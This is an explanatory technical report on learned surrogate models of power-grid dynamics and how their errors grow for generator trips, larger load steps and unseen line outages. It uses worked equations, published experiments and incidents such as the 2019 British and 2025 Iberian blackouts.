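# How learned models of power-grid dynamics behave under generator trips and load changes outside their training data

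## What is a learned model of grid dynamics, and what lies outside its training?

An electric power grid connects generators to customers through a network of lines and transformers, and the power going in has to match the power going out at nearly every moment. When a line fails or a power station shuts down, the two no longer match, and voltages, frequencies and the angles of the generators' rotors start to change. They usually settle within seconds, but sometimes they don't, and a local fault becomes a regional blackout. Dynamic simulation calculates these changes in advance from the equations of the machines and the network.

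Operators run such simulations for a list of contingencies, which are losses of a line, generator or other component that they plan for. Under the usual standard, N-1, the grid must survive the loss of any single component. N-2 and N-k refer to two or k losses. ENTSO-E's *Dynamic Security Assessment (DSA)* (2017), a guide from the association of Europe's transmission operators, defines stability as the ability to regain equilibrium after a disturbance with every variable staying within bounds. The European rule it reproduces requires each operator to assess dynamic stability at least once a year, and again after any significant change if stability is what limits the grid. North American standards require a real-time assessment, including contingency analysis, every 30 minutes, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

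Dynamic checks at that pace are fairly new. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, began using a tool for them in real time in November 2024. *Online Stability Assessment at ERCOT* (Madam, 2025) reports that ERCOT assesses stability every 10 minutes, but the new tool calculates only some of the limits on power transfer. Engineers still calculate some of the others in offline studies, and the online runs require a great deal of computing power.

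Simulating a grid is slow because the solver, the conventional program that integrates the grid's equations numerically, has to advance in small time steps and handle a large set of nonlinear equations at each one. Cui, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *A Frequency Domain Approach to Predict Power System Transients*, say that a moderately sized grid takes minutes of computing for seconds of trajectory. Cosmin Petra, who works on grid optimisation at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), speaks of hours or days for 60 seconds. Operators therefore simulate a limited number of scenarios ahead of time and, as Cui and colleagues note, tend to keep the grid close to those.

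A surrogate is a neural network trained to reproduce the solver's results. It replaces the solver's many small steps with a fixed series of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can carry out for many cases at once. In *Can Time Series Foundation Models Serve as Surrogates for Power Systems* (Miguel, Leao and Feng, 2026), the surrogate took 35.5 milliseconds and the solver took 20 seconds on a small test grid with nine buses (network nodes), a speedup of 563 times. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 924 to 1,232 times, but the surrogate ran on a graphics processor and the solver on one core of an ordinary processor, so part of the speedup comes from the hardware.

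Building a surrogate also takes computing time. In *Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation*, Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer (2025) spent 2,056 seconds generating training cases and 2,308 seconds training, for a grid that the solver simulates in 0.20 seconds per run. They put the break-even point at 6.9 million runs, but they divided the up-front time by the surrogate's own running time. Dividing by the time saved on each run gives about 22,000 runs. A surrogate has to replace many solver runs to be worth building, which is one reason to want it to cover many different disturbances.

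### The equations behind the simulation

Nearly all the work in this field starts from the same pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

Here x stands for the differential states, which cannot change instantly: rotor angles and speeds, voltages inside the generators, and the settings of their controllers. The algebraic states y are the network's voltages and currents, which circuit laws determine instantly for any given x. The external inputs u include the power that generators feed in, the power that customers draw, and the switching of protective equipment. The function f gives the rate at which each differential state changes, and g expresses the requirement that currents and power balance at every bus. Together, the two equations form a system of differential-algebraic equations.

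*Acceleration of Power System Dynamic Simulations using a Deep Equilibrium Layer* (Bossart, Lara and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that first solves the network for a balanced flow of power, then finds the internal state of each device that stays constant at that flow, and then applies the disturbance and integrates forward in time. A load step, which is a sudden rise or fall in the power drawn somewhere on the grid, changes numbers in the equations, while a generator trip, which is the sudden disconnection of a running generator, removes that machine's equations.

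The part of f that matters most for stability is the swing equation, which describes how a generator's rotor moves. Schlegel, Taylor and Farrokhabadi (2025), in *Operator Learning for Power Systems Simulation*, use it for one generator connected by a single line to a grid so large that its voltage and frequency stay fixed:

d²δ/dt² = (πf₀/H) · (Pₘ − D·dδ/dt − (|E||V|/X)·sin δ)

The angle δ is the rotor's position relative to the rest of the grid, and f₀ is the nominal frequency, 60 hertz in North America. H measures inertia, the energy stored in the rotating mass, and D is a damping coefficient. Pₘ is the mechanical power the turbine delivers. The term with sin δ is the electrical power leaving the machine, where E and V are the voltages of the machine and the grid, and X is the reactance of the line between them, its opposition to alternating current. The rotor speeds up when more power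 comes in than goes out, and it speeds up more slowly when inertia is larger.

A calculation with this paper's numbers shows why dynamics matter. The line can carry at most |E||V|/X = 2.08 units of power, and a balanced state exists for any turbine power up to that value. For a sudden increase in turbine power from 0.4, however, the paper's formula for the case without damping puts the limit of stability at about 1.63. If the power jumps to a value between 1.63 and 2.08, the machine never reaches the balanced state, because the rotor swings too far and the generator falls out of step with the grid (loss of synchronism).

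A steady-state surrogate cannot detect this because it predicts only the balanced state (the power flow) or the cheapest way to supply the load (the optimal power flow), not how the grid changes over time. ENTSO-E makes the same point about steady-state checks in general, citing real incidents in which they were not enough. Steady-state surrogates can also be physically inconsistent. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) examines neural networks that predict voltages accurately, even though the power flows implied by those voltages do not balance. Evidence from steady-state surrogates applies only indirectly to dynamic ones, so the two need separate labels wherever both appear.

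### Four kinds of dynamic surrogate

A dynamic surrogate predicts how voltages, frequencies and rotor angles move over the seconds after a disturbance. This definition excludes a large older literature on networks that only classify a case as stable or unstable. Cui and colleagues and Arowolo and colleagues both point out that an operator deciding where to disconnect customers needs the magnitudes of these quantities.

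The most direct design maps a starting state to a whole trajectory. One example is the deep operator network, or DeepONet, which combines two networks. Arowolo and colleagues built one for a nine-bus grid with three generators. One network takes 24 numbers describing the initial state and the change in power, and the other takes a time t. Each returns a list of numbers. The model multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products to predict the value at time t. It produces two seconds of movement for every generator without stepping through time.

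The Fourier neural operator reaches the same goal using frequencies. It breaks a short stretch of trajectory into oscillations, multiplies the main ones by learned weights, and converts the result back into a trajectory. Cui and colleagues brought the method to power grids, reasoning that a grid's swings, however complicated they look, consist mostly of a few dominant oscillations. Bhattacharva and Bagchi (2026), in *Learned Graph Bases for Neural Operators on Power-System Transients*, developed it further on a 48-generator model of the north-eastern North American grid. Their operator takes a short window just after a fault, with the fault's type and line, and predicts the angle, frequency deviation and voltage of all 48 machines at 150 instants over 4.5 seconds.

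A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, instead outputs the rate of change, dx/dt, which a numerical integrator adds up over time. An error in the rate shifts the state slightly, and the model computes the next rate from that shifted state, so errors can build up. However, the integrator can use a different time step from the one in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues trained several models on data with steps of 100 milliseconds and then ran them at 50 microseconds. The typical error of their Fourier neural operator rose from 0.0186 to 0.0302. A neural ODE working on a compressed version of the state started with a larger error but degraded less, from 0.0275 to 0.0296.

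Other designs keep the solver and replace only a part of the grid inside it. In the arrangement of Bossart and colleagues the solver passes a voltage to the surrogate at the point of connection and receives a current in return. Much of the early work took this route:

- Moya, Mollaali and colleagues (2023), in *On Approximating the Dynamic Response of Synchronous Generators via Operator Learning*, had a DeepONet stand in for one generator. It takes the machine's present state and the currents and voltage at its terminals, and returns the state one step later, over and over.
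- Stiasny, Chatzivasileiadis and Zhang (2023), in *PINNSim*, used networks for single components and a root-finding algorithm to make them agree, on a nine-bus grid.
- Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Aware Neural Dynamic Equivalence of Power Systems*, replaced everything outside New England in the 48-generator model with a neural ODE.

More recent work also applies learned models to inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026) is one example.

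The particular risk here is interface error, the error in the quantities that a component's surrogate passes to the rest of the simulator. A slightly wrong current produces a slightly wrong voltage, which comes back as the surrogate's next input. Shen and colleagues give a stark example: a conventional deep network matched its training data almost perfectly and then failed to produce a usable response once they connected it to the simulated New England grid. Accuracy on a component alone is weak evidence about accuracy in the loop. (The categories overlap, of course. Bossart's and Shen's surrogates are both neural ODEs; what sets them apart is where they sit.)

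The newest designs start from a model already trained on other data. Miguel and colleagues took Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model for time series, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a modest number of grid cases. It takes three seconds of measurements from before the disturbance and the power that the loads will draw afterwards, and predicts the voltage, angle, frequency and rate of change of frequency at nine buses for the next 4.26 seconds. All their disturbances are load changes. Zhao and colleagues trained DynGridFM on nine simulated grids with different machines and controllers, then fine-tuned it on a tenth. Its inputs are the initial state, a description of every component and connection, and the disturbance. *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that continues any trajectory from a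 short measured opening and is intended for zero-shot use, meaning use on a new grid without any training on that grid.

A surrogate's inputs determine its uses more than its architecture does. The models of Cui, of Bhattacharva and Bagchi, and of Li all start from a stretch of measured or simulated grid behavior. After a real fault, sensors can record the first moments of the response. A hypothetical fault on a planner's list has no measurements, so a solver must first simulate those moments. DynGridFM takes the disturbance itself as an input, so it could work through such a list without a solver.

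### Inside and outside the training range

The training range is the set of operating conditions and disturbances from which the training cases come. Zhao and colleagues, for example, drew load levels between 80% and 120% of normal, with one machine out of service in half the cases. Then either the load at one bus changed by 5% to 20%, or a short circuit struck a bus for 50 milliseconds. This is quite a broad range by the standards of the field, but it contains no generator trip, because when a machine is out of service from the start, the grid is already in balance without it. The range also includes fewer high-load cases than the sampling rule suggests, because the initial power flow failed to converge in 26% of attempts, mostly at high load, and the team discarded those cases and drew again.

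Interpolation is prediction for a case within the training range, and extrapolation is prediction for a case outside it. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the cases in training and the cases in use. If heavily loaded hours make up 1% of the training cases but 20% of the hours in a hot summer, the distribution has shifted even though every hour lies within the training range. Arowolo and colleagues define extrapolation in this broader sense, but the cases they test do lie outside the training range. A new combination of familiar conditions can also require extrapolation. For example, a surrogate trained on line outages at normal load, and on high load with all lines in service, extrapolates when an outage occurs at high load.

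A case can leave the training range in three rather different ways.

A test case can fall outside the training data because a quantity that varied in training changes by a larger amount, while the equations stay the same. For example, Arowolo and colleagues trained on changes of up to 50% in each generator's power, in either direction, and tested on reductions of 50% to 70%.

A case can also lie outside the training data because the grid has lost a component. In another experiment, the same authors trained a model on the loss of any one of four lines and tested it on the loss of one of two others. The training data contain no example of the network that remains, and because line numbers are only labels, losing line 8 can't be treated as a slightly larger version of losing line 7.

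The grid's behaviour can also change in kind. In the single-generator example above, raising the turbine power to 1.6 makes the rotor swing out and come back, but raising it only slightly further, to 1.7, makes it run away. When Schlegel and colleagues trained models only on stable trajectories, all of them performed poorly beyond the stability threshold. Arowolo and colleagues used only cases in which the grid stays stable, so their larger power changes test only extrapolation to larger inputs. In practice, larger inputs and changes in kind often occur together, because a larger load step is more likely to push the grid past a stability threshold.

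*Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) divides cases outside the training data differently, into new operating conditions, new faults and new grids. These categories are a useful checklist for the inputs, and readers should always ask which of them a claim of "generalisation" in this literature refers to. But the paper groups stable and unstable outcomes together under operating conditions, and separating them matters most for a safety question.

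### How to measure the error

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the prediction and the solver's output at each instant. It is the standard target for training because it is smooth and easy to minimise. The maximum absolute error is the largest single difference. Suppose a surrogate predicts frequency at 200 instants and is exactly right at all but the lowest point, where it is wrong by 1 hertz. The mean squared error is 0.005, which looks excellent, but the maximum absolute error is 1 hertz. On a real grid, a difference of that size could determine whether under-frequency load shedding (the automatic disconnection of customers when frequency falls below set thresholds) operates.

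The relative L2 error makes cases of different sizes comparable. It is the square root of the summed squared differences, divided by the square root of the summed squares of the true values:

relative L2 error = ‖prediction − truth‖ / ‖truth‖

A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of zero everywhere scores exactly 1.

All three describe one trajectory, but a published result usually averages over hundreds, and the choice of test cases can affect that average more than the choice of model. One of Bhattacharva and Bagchi's test sets has 159 cases at normal load and 41 on a heavily loaded grid, a condition their model was not trained on. Their baseline Fourier operator has a mean relative L2 error of 0.0885 on the normal cases and 0.833 on the heavily loaded ones, which is not much better than predicting zero. The average over all 200 cases is 0.24. If only two of the 200 cases were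 heavily loaded, the same model would average about 0.096, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it fails on them. Of the 41 heavily loaded cases, 31 are unstable, so the average hides mostly the cases that an operator runs the simulation to find. Bhattacharva and Bagchi remark that the composition of the test set changed the overall error more than any modelling choice they studied, and they report the two groups separately for that reason. Medians hide these failures even more. Zhao and colleagues report median errors, which stay the same however bad the worst cases become.

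### Why no training set covers everything

Training on every case that could occur is impractical for a large grid because there are too many to simulate. A grid with N components has N single losses, and the number of ways to lose k of them at once is the binomial coefficient "N choose k". For 1,000 components, that is 1,000 single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Miguel and colleagues' solver took 20 seconds to simulate a grid with only nine buses. At that speed, simulating each pair once would occupy one machine for 116 days. Repeating this at ten load levels would take more than three years, even without varying the wind, the sun, or which generators are running. A real grid with 1,000 components would also take far longer per run.

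Speed alone does not solve the problem of having so many contingency combinations to check. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026), which covers steady-state checks, notes that a fast learned screener still has to score every combination, and proposes generating a limited number of likely dangerous ones instead. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) samples probable operating conditions for its dynamic simulations and can screen the contingencies first. Both approaches are sensible but leave most combinations unexamined.

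Arowolo and colleagues state more generally that the number of training cases needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of three inputs make 1,000 combinations, and ten values for each of 24 inputs make 10 to the power of 24. Their own results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some inputs. When they went from 3 inputs to 24 and kept the training set at 10,000 cases, the largest error within the training range fell. A network can interpolate between examples of quantities that vary smoothly, such as voltage and power, but there are no intermediate cases between a grid that has a particular line and one that has lost it.

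## What do a generator trip and a jump in load do to a grid?

A generator trip and a sudden rise in load both leave customers drawing more power than the turbines deliver. Before any control system acts, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the generators and their turbines, which are heavy and spin in step with the grid's frequency. As they lose energy, they slow down, and frequency falls across the whole grid.

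ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Abnormal Operations*, a set of training slides for engineers, describes a fairly fixed order of events after the disturbance. Inertia determines how fast frequency falls at the start. Within seconds, controllers called governors respond to the drop in turbine speed by opening the turbines' valves, which adds power. Batteries can also add power. Frequency reaches its lowest point, the nadir, when the added power matches the shortfall, and then partly recovers. If frequency falls too far before the added power catches up, relays start under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects customers one block at a time. Finally, operators call on other plants, which brings frequency back to normal and frees the governors for the next event.

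Great Britain's load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz on a grid that normally runs at 50 Hz. According to NESO, the country's system operator, the scheme has nine blocks and covers at least 60% of a distribution company's demand at the national peak. Karacelebi and Cremer (2025), in *Power system frequency monitoring and emergency control with neural ordinary differential equations*, point out that load shedding depends on both the frequency and its rate of change. A learned model of the grid's dynamics therefore has to predict accurately both how fast the frequency falls and how low it gets.

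### The first slope

The energy E stored in the rotating machines is proportional to the square of the frequency. When an amount of power ΔP is missing, E shrinks at the rate ΔP, and it follows that frequency f initially changes at the rate

df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency. This is the swing equation added up over all the machines, at the instant before damping and governors have had time to contribute.

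In a 50 Hz island grid whose machines store 12 GW-seconds of energy, a 0.6 GW jump in load makes frequency start to fall at 50 × 0.6 / (2 × 12) = 1.25 Hz per second. If a generator producing 0.6 GW trips instead, the power shortfall is the same, but the grid also loses the 2.8 GW-seconds stored in that generator's rotor. With 9.2 GW-seconds left, frequency starts to fall at 50 × 0.6 / (2 × 9.2) = 1.63 Hz per second. Without governor action, frequency would reach 48.8 Hz after 0.96 seconds in the load case and 0.74 seconds in the trip, so governors and batteries have nearly a quarter less time to respond to the trip.

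The trip also removes a governor, its share of the reserve, and a source of voltage support. Besides the power that does useful work, alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and equipment. Too little reactive power in an area lowers the voltage there, and too much raises it. Generators can supply or absorb reactive power, so the voltage near a lost machine may fall if the machine was supplying it or rise if the machine was absorbing it. A load step also disturbs voltages, but every machine remains connected to correct them.

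### When the reserve runs out

Frequency does not keep falling in proportion to the missing power, because governors have limited headroom. Let x be the fractional drop in frequency, so that x = 0.01 means 0.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid. Suppose that governors supply 20x of the system load, up to a maximum of 0.10. The load itself contributes x, because motors draw less power as they slow down (this is the damping). If a fraction s of the system load is missing, frequency settles where

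min(20x, 0.10) + x = s

For a load step of 10%, 21x = 0.10, and frequency drops by about 0.24 Hz. Scaling linearly to a 15% step predicts a drop of 0.36 Hz, but the governors would then have to supply 14.3% of the load, and they can supply only 10%. Damping must cover the other 5%, so x = 0.05 and frequency drops by 2.5 Hz, to 47.5 Hz. A real grid would not settle there, because under the British threshold load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz, which the formula reaches at a step of 12.4%.

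The bend lies at 10.5%. Below it, each additional 1% of load costs 0.024 Hz, and above it 0.5 Hz, which is 21 times as much. A surrogate trained on steps of up to 10% could reproduce every one of its training cases perfectly, and those cases would contain no trace of the bend. (The formula also flatters the grid a little. It gives the frequency at which the grid settles, and the nadir is usually deeper because governors take seconds to act.)

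A generator trip moves the bend, where the governors run out of reserve, to a smaller power shortfall. If a 10% shortfall comes from losing a generator that carried a fifth of the governor reserve, the remaining governors supply min(16x, 0.08), where x is the fractional drop in frequency. Damping covers the other 2%, and frequency falls by 1.0 Hz, compared with 0.24 Hz for a load step of the same size.

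### A generator that is out and a generator that trips

Papers on surrogates use "generator outage" for two situations. In the first, the generator is already out of service when the simulation starts. The solver finds a balanced state in which the other machines supply its share of the power, and the grid stays in that state until some other disturbance occurs. In the second, the generator is running when the simulation starts and disconnects partway through. The remaining rotors cannot change their speed or angle instantly, so just after the trip they still have the speeds and angles they had when the generator was connected.

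When the 0.6 GW generator on the island trips, frequency initially falls at 1.63 Hz per second. If the generator is already out, the initial slope is zero, but a 0.6 GW jump in load then makes frequency fall at the same 1.63 Hz per second. The rates match because a generator in steady operation affects the other machines as a negative load at its bus would, and a trip removes that negative load. A trip is therefore the same disturbance as a load step at the generator's bus, equal to its entire active and reactive output, on a grid that already lacks the generator.

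A training set can therefore contain many outages and load steps but no disturbance similar to a generator trip. This is true of Zhao and colleagues' training cases, in which the load change at a single bus will usually be far smaller than the output of a whole generator.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Real generator trips seldom happen one at a time. At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line north of London, and the line's protection cleared the fault within 74 milliseconds. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by National Grid ESO, the company that then operated the British system, describes what followed. About 150 MW of small generators on local networks disconnected, as engineers would expect after a strike. The Hornsea offshore wind farm then cut its output by 737 MW because its turbine controllers reacted wrongly to an electrical resonance,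 and a 244 MW steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped because of conflicting speed signals. Neither of these two losses should have happened, and together with the small generators they took 1,131 MW off the grid within about a second.

Many small British generators had relays that disconnected them when frequency changed faster than about 0.125 Hz per second, which can mean that their part of the network has separated from the rest. The grid was storing 210 GW-seconds at the time. By the slope formula, the 1,000 MW loss that the operator had prepared for gives 0.119 Hz per second, just below the relays' threshold, and 1,131 MW gives 0.135, just above it. The relays disconnected another 350 MW, which brought the total loss to 1,481 MW. This check is rough because the actual slope varied from place to place, but it suggests that the margin was small. A training set of losses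 up to 1,000 MW at that inertia would have contained hardly any cases in which these relays acted.

The operator was holding 1,022 MW of automatic response. Frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz, 25 seconds after the lightning, and had recovered to 49.2 Hz when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 MW. No reserve remained. At 76 seconds after the lightning, frequency reached 48.8 Hz and load shedding disconnected 931 MW of demand, or about 1.15 million customers. A second gas turbine tripped nine seconds later, bringing the total generation lost to 1,878 MW. The UK government's *GB POWER SYSTEM* (2019) puts the loss at around 2,100 MW. Most of the difference is accounted for by a net 200 MW that National Grid ESO estimates disconnected when frequency fell below 49 Hz.

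The formula for a grid with no reserve left fits that last drop surprisingly well. The 210 MW turbine supplied 0.72% of the 29 GW load. Losing it would have lowered frequency by less than 0.02 Hz if reserve had remained, but with none left the formula gives a drop of 0.36 Hz, from 49.2 Hz to 48.84 Hz. Some of this agreement is luck, because other generators disconnected in the same half-minute and the control room was calling up more reserve.

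On 1 July 2019, a cable from Belgium tripped while delivering 1,000 MW to Britain, a loss within the planned range. Load, inertia and reserve were all close to their values on 9 August. Frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz, a drop of less than 0.5 Hz. Scaling that drop in proportion to the 1,691 MW lost on 9 August predicts a low point above 49.15 Hz. Frequency actually fell to 48.8 Hz that day, even though the losses were spread over a minute and the response had time to act.

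National Grid ESO checked 945 MW of the fast response it had contracted and found that providers had delivered 89% of it. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) concludes that fuller delivery could have avoided the widespread disconnection. Even an operator that knows exactly how much reserve it has contracted therefore can't be certain where the bend is.

Once engineers had entered the losses, a conventional simulation closely reproduced the recorded frequency. Determining the losses was harder. The protection that acted at 49 Hz was unexpected, and estimates of how much small generation had disconnected ranged from 462 MW, reported by distribution companies, to 580 MW, in National Grid ESO's simulation. A surrogate is trained on a solver's simulations, so if the solver's model leaves out a relay, the training cases do too.

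The British event also lasted longer than the predictions of the current surrogates described in the previous section, which cover between 2 and 4.5 seconds. Frequency was still falling 20 seconds after those predictions would have ended.

### Data centres in Northern Virginia

When a grid suddenly loses load, its frequency rises. According to ESIG's slides, this is easier to recover from than a fall in frequency, because governors only have to reduce output. The industry has not usually treated high frequency as a major concern, according to the same slides, but data centres are changing that.

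On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. The line's automatic controls tried several times to switch it back on, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it data centres. The data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, had disconnected them and moved them to backup power. Many had a scheme that counts voltage dips and disconnects from the grid after three within a minute. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

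Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the grid of eastern North America is so large, but local voltage climbed to 7% above nominal and operators had to bring it down. The counting scheme is difficult for a learned model. Each short circuit lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, much like the 50-millisecond faults in Zhao and colleagues' training cases, so each dip looks ordinary on its own. But the load's response to the third dip depended on the two before it, and a training set with one fault per case has no examples of that dependence.

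A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected when a mechanical failure took out another 230 kV line. The loss of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3.8%. Protection had cleared the original fault normally, and PJM believes the data centres should have stayed connected. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

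NERC (2026) says that it has analysed numerous losses like these two since 2022, in both the eastern and the Texas grids, and that planning studies did not predict them. In May 2026 it issued its highest level of alert about computational loads, a category that covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the alert: sudden large reductions initiated by customers' own equipment, and significant oscillations in demand. Both happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to react. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) compares the speed of the reductions, some of them above 1,000 MW, to that of a large generator trip.

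The load also has to reconnect, and according to NERC's review of the 2024 event, uncontrolled reconnection could cause further problems. If 1,500 MW returned as abruptly as it had left, the grid's load would jump by one and a half times the loss that Britain had prepared for in August 2019.

### Iberia, 28 April 2025

The blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal also began with generator trips, but it spread because voltage rose. Much of Spain's wind and solar generation ran at a fixed power factor, so each plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to its output, regardless of voltage. When a plant cut its output or tripped, it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants.

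ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, lists three large steps:

- 355 MW near Granada at 12:32:57
- 727 MW near Badajoz at 12:33:16
- 928 MW across five provinces at 12:33:17

By 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected. Frequency fell to 48 Hz in those last seconds, according to an early ENTSO-E timeline relayed by EPRI (2025). Digital Substation reports that Spain and Portugal lost all their load, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively.

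Load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page report, explains that the defence plans were meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers frequency. Disconnecting customers helps with such a shortage, but it does little for a grid whose voltage is too high, and taking load off lines tends to raise voltage further.

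More inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of the European grid either. The panel's simulations indicate that the trips weakened the pull that keeps generators synchronised too quickly for more rotating mass to help. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC, also rejects lack of inertia as the cause. The formula for the initial slope of frequency is therefore a poor guide to this event, and so is any surrogate that predicts only frequency.

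Historical data would not have helped much with the blackout of 28 April 2025. It was the first on the continental grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Voltage in Spain also exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report. The official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

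Schlegel and colleagues cite the blackout as a reason to develop faster simulation. That is partly fair, but ENTSO-E's summary of the causes does not include slow simulation. Many generators had protection settings that differed from the applicable requirements, and some tripped at voltages they should have withstood. Rooftop solar systems, which operators mostly could not observe, also disconnected. A simulator that assumed the required settings would have missed these trips, however fast it ran.

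### The largest loss that planners assume

Under the British standard in 2019, a normal loss, typically around 1,000 MW, was not allowed to move frequency by more than 0.5 Hz. An infrequent loss, of at most 1,260 MW, was allowed to push frequency outside that band for up to a minute. The 1,481 MW lost in the opening seconds on 9 August exceeded both, mainly because independent failures coincided and small generators reacted to the resulting disturbance. Even a complete list of single losses would not have included that combination.

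Iberia was different because the continental grid had enough reserve to cover the imbalance, but Spain could not hold down its voltage. European rules size the whole continental grid's reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, a requirement that does not address voltage. Power Magazine's account includes about 700 MW of reductions and small disconnections before the three large trips, which brings the lost generation to roughly 2,700 MW by 12:33:18. Net demand on the local networks had also risen by 317 MW, so the total imbalance was close to 3,000 MW, and it built up over more than a minute.

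According to NERC's review, the North American grid had historically been prepared for large losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of load on the scale of 2024. PJM (2026) asked the federal regulator in November to approve a requirement that computational loads of 50 MW or more stay connected through routine voltage and frequency disturbances. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030, so the worst-case load loss that planners and training sets should include will probably grow unless the requirement works.

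## Is a larger power change or an unseen outage harder for a model?

Arowolo and colleagues found that an unseen outage was far harder for a model than a larger power change. They trained the same kind of network for each, on the same nine-bus grid and with the same number of cases, then tested each model outside its training range. The largest error in rotor angle grew by a factor of five when the power changes were larger than any in training, and by a factor of about 400 when the grid lost a line that it had never lost in training.

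### How the experiment worked

The grid has three generators and nine lines. The team left in place the three lines that each connect a generator, because removing one would cut its generator off. The other six form a ring. To keep the problem small, the team gave each generator a fixed internal voltage and treated each load as a constant impedance. These assumptions let the team eliminate all buses except the generators' from the equations (Kron reduction), which leaves an equivalent network with three nodes. For each generator, the DeepONet predicts six quantities: rotor angle, frequency deviation, two components of the current, and voltage magnitude and angle.

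In the simplest version, the grid always starts from the same state, and the model receives only the change in each generator's power. A harder version varies the starting voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 of nominal, and the starting angles within windows two degrees wide. In both versions, as before, power changes by up to 50% either way in training and falls by 50% to 70% in the outside test. The outage version also varies the starting state. It removes one of lines 4 to 7 in training, and line 8 or 9 in the outside test.

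Every version had 10,000 training cases, 1,000 test cases from inside the training range and 1,000 from outside it. The team repeated each experiment five times, with new initial weights and a new random split of the data.

The power test is harder than its range suggests, because all three generators lose at least half their power at once. The three changes are independent in training, so all three generators lose more than 40% in only about ten of the 10,000 cases. The test cases therefore lie beyond a corner of the training range that contains very little data.

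### The errors inside and outside the training range

The table gives the largest absolute errors, first inside the training range and then outside it. Frequency and voltage are fractions of their nominal values, and the angle is in radians, going by the paper's equations.

| Disturbance | Starting state | Rotor angle | Frequency | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power change | Fixed | 0.09 → 0.12 | 0.0006 → 0.0007 | 0.01 → 0.009 |
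| Power change | Variable | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.00007 → 0.0006 | 0.001 → 0.007 |
| Line outage | Variable | 0.01 → 4.14 | 0.0001 → 0.02 | 0.0001 → 0.08 |

On a 60 Hz grid, the frequency error for larger power changes is about 0.04 Hz, which an operator could probably tolerate. For unseen outages, it is 1.2 Hz, as large as the drop from normal frequency that triggers load shedding in Britain.

An angle error of 4.14 radians is 237 degrees, about two thirds of a full turn. Some of it may be harmless, because power flows depend only on the differences between angles. An error shared by all three machines would have no physical meaning, but the published figures don't separate the shared part. A shared angle error can't explain the errors in current, though. The largest was 1.76 units, which at normal voltage corresponds to more power than the largest generator produces (1.61 units).

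A largest error can come from a single bad case, so the averages matter too. The average voltage error rose from 0.003% to 0.03% for larger power changes with a variable start, and from 0.0004% to 1.04% for unseen outages. Since the worst voltage error for outages was 8%, an average of 1% means that the model was wrong across much of the test set. (The percentage errors for frequency deviation are useless. They run to hundreds of thousands of percent even inside the training range, presumably because the true deviation is often close to zero.)

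Arowolo and colleagues describe the results for power changes as comparable inside and outside the training range. That is generous for the variable starting state, where the frequency error grew almost ninefold. This increase is borderline under their own criterion for reliable extrapolation, which is that the two errors have the same order of magnitude. With a fixed starting state the error hardly grew, but inside the training range it was already three times as large as with a variable one. The absolute error matters more to an operator than the ratio, and by that measure both models for power changes did quite well.

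### Why the outage model looked best

Of the three models, the outage model had the smallest angle error inside the training range but failed worst outside it. Someone choosing a model by its ordinary test score would therefore have picked this one.

Arowolo and colleagues attribute the good score to simple trajectories, because a nearly flat signal is much easier to learn than one with irregular oscillations. The test set probably contributed too, since its 1,000 cases use the same four networks as the training set, which contains each about 2,500 times. When the researchers plotted the model's inputs in two dimensions, the training cases formed four separate clusters, which they suggest the model may learn separately. The error of 0.01 therefore measures accuracy on four networks the model was trained on, with slightly different starting states.

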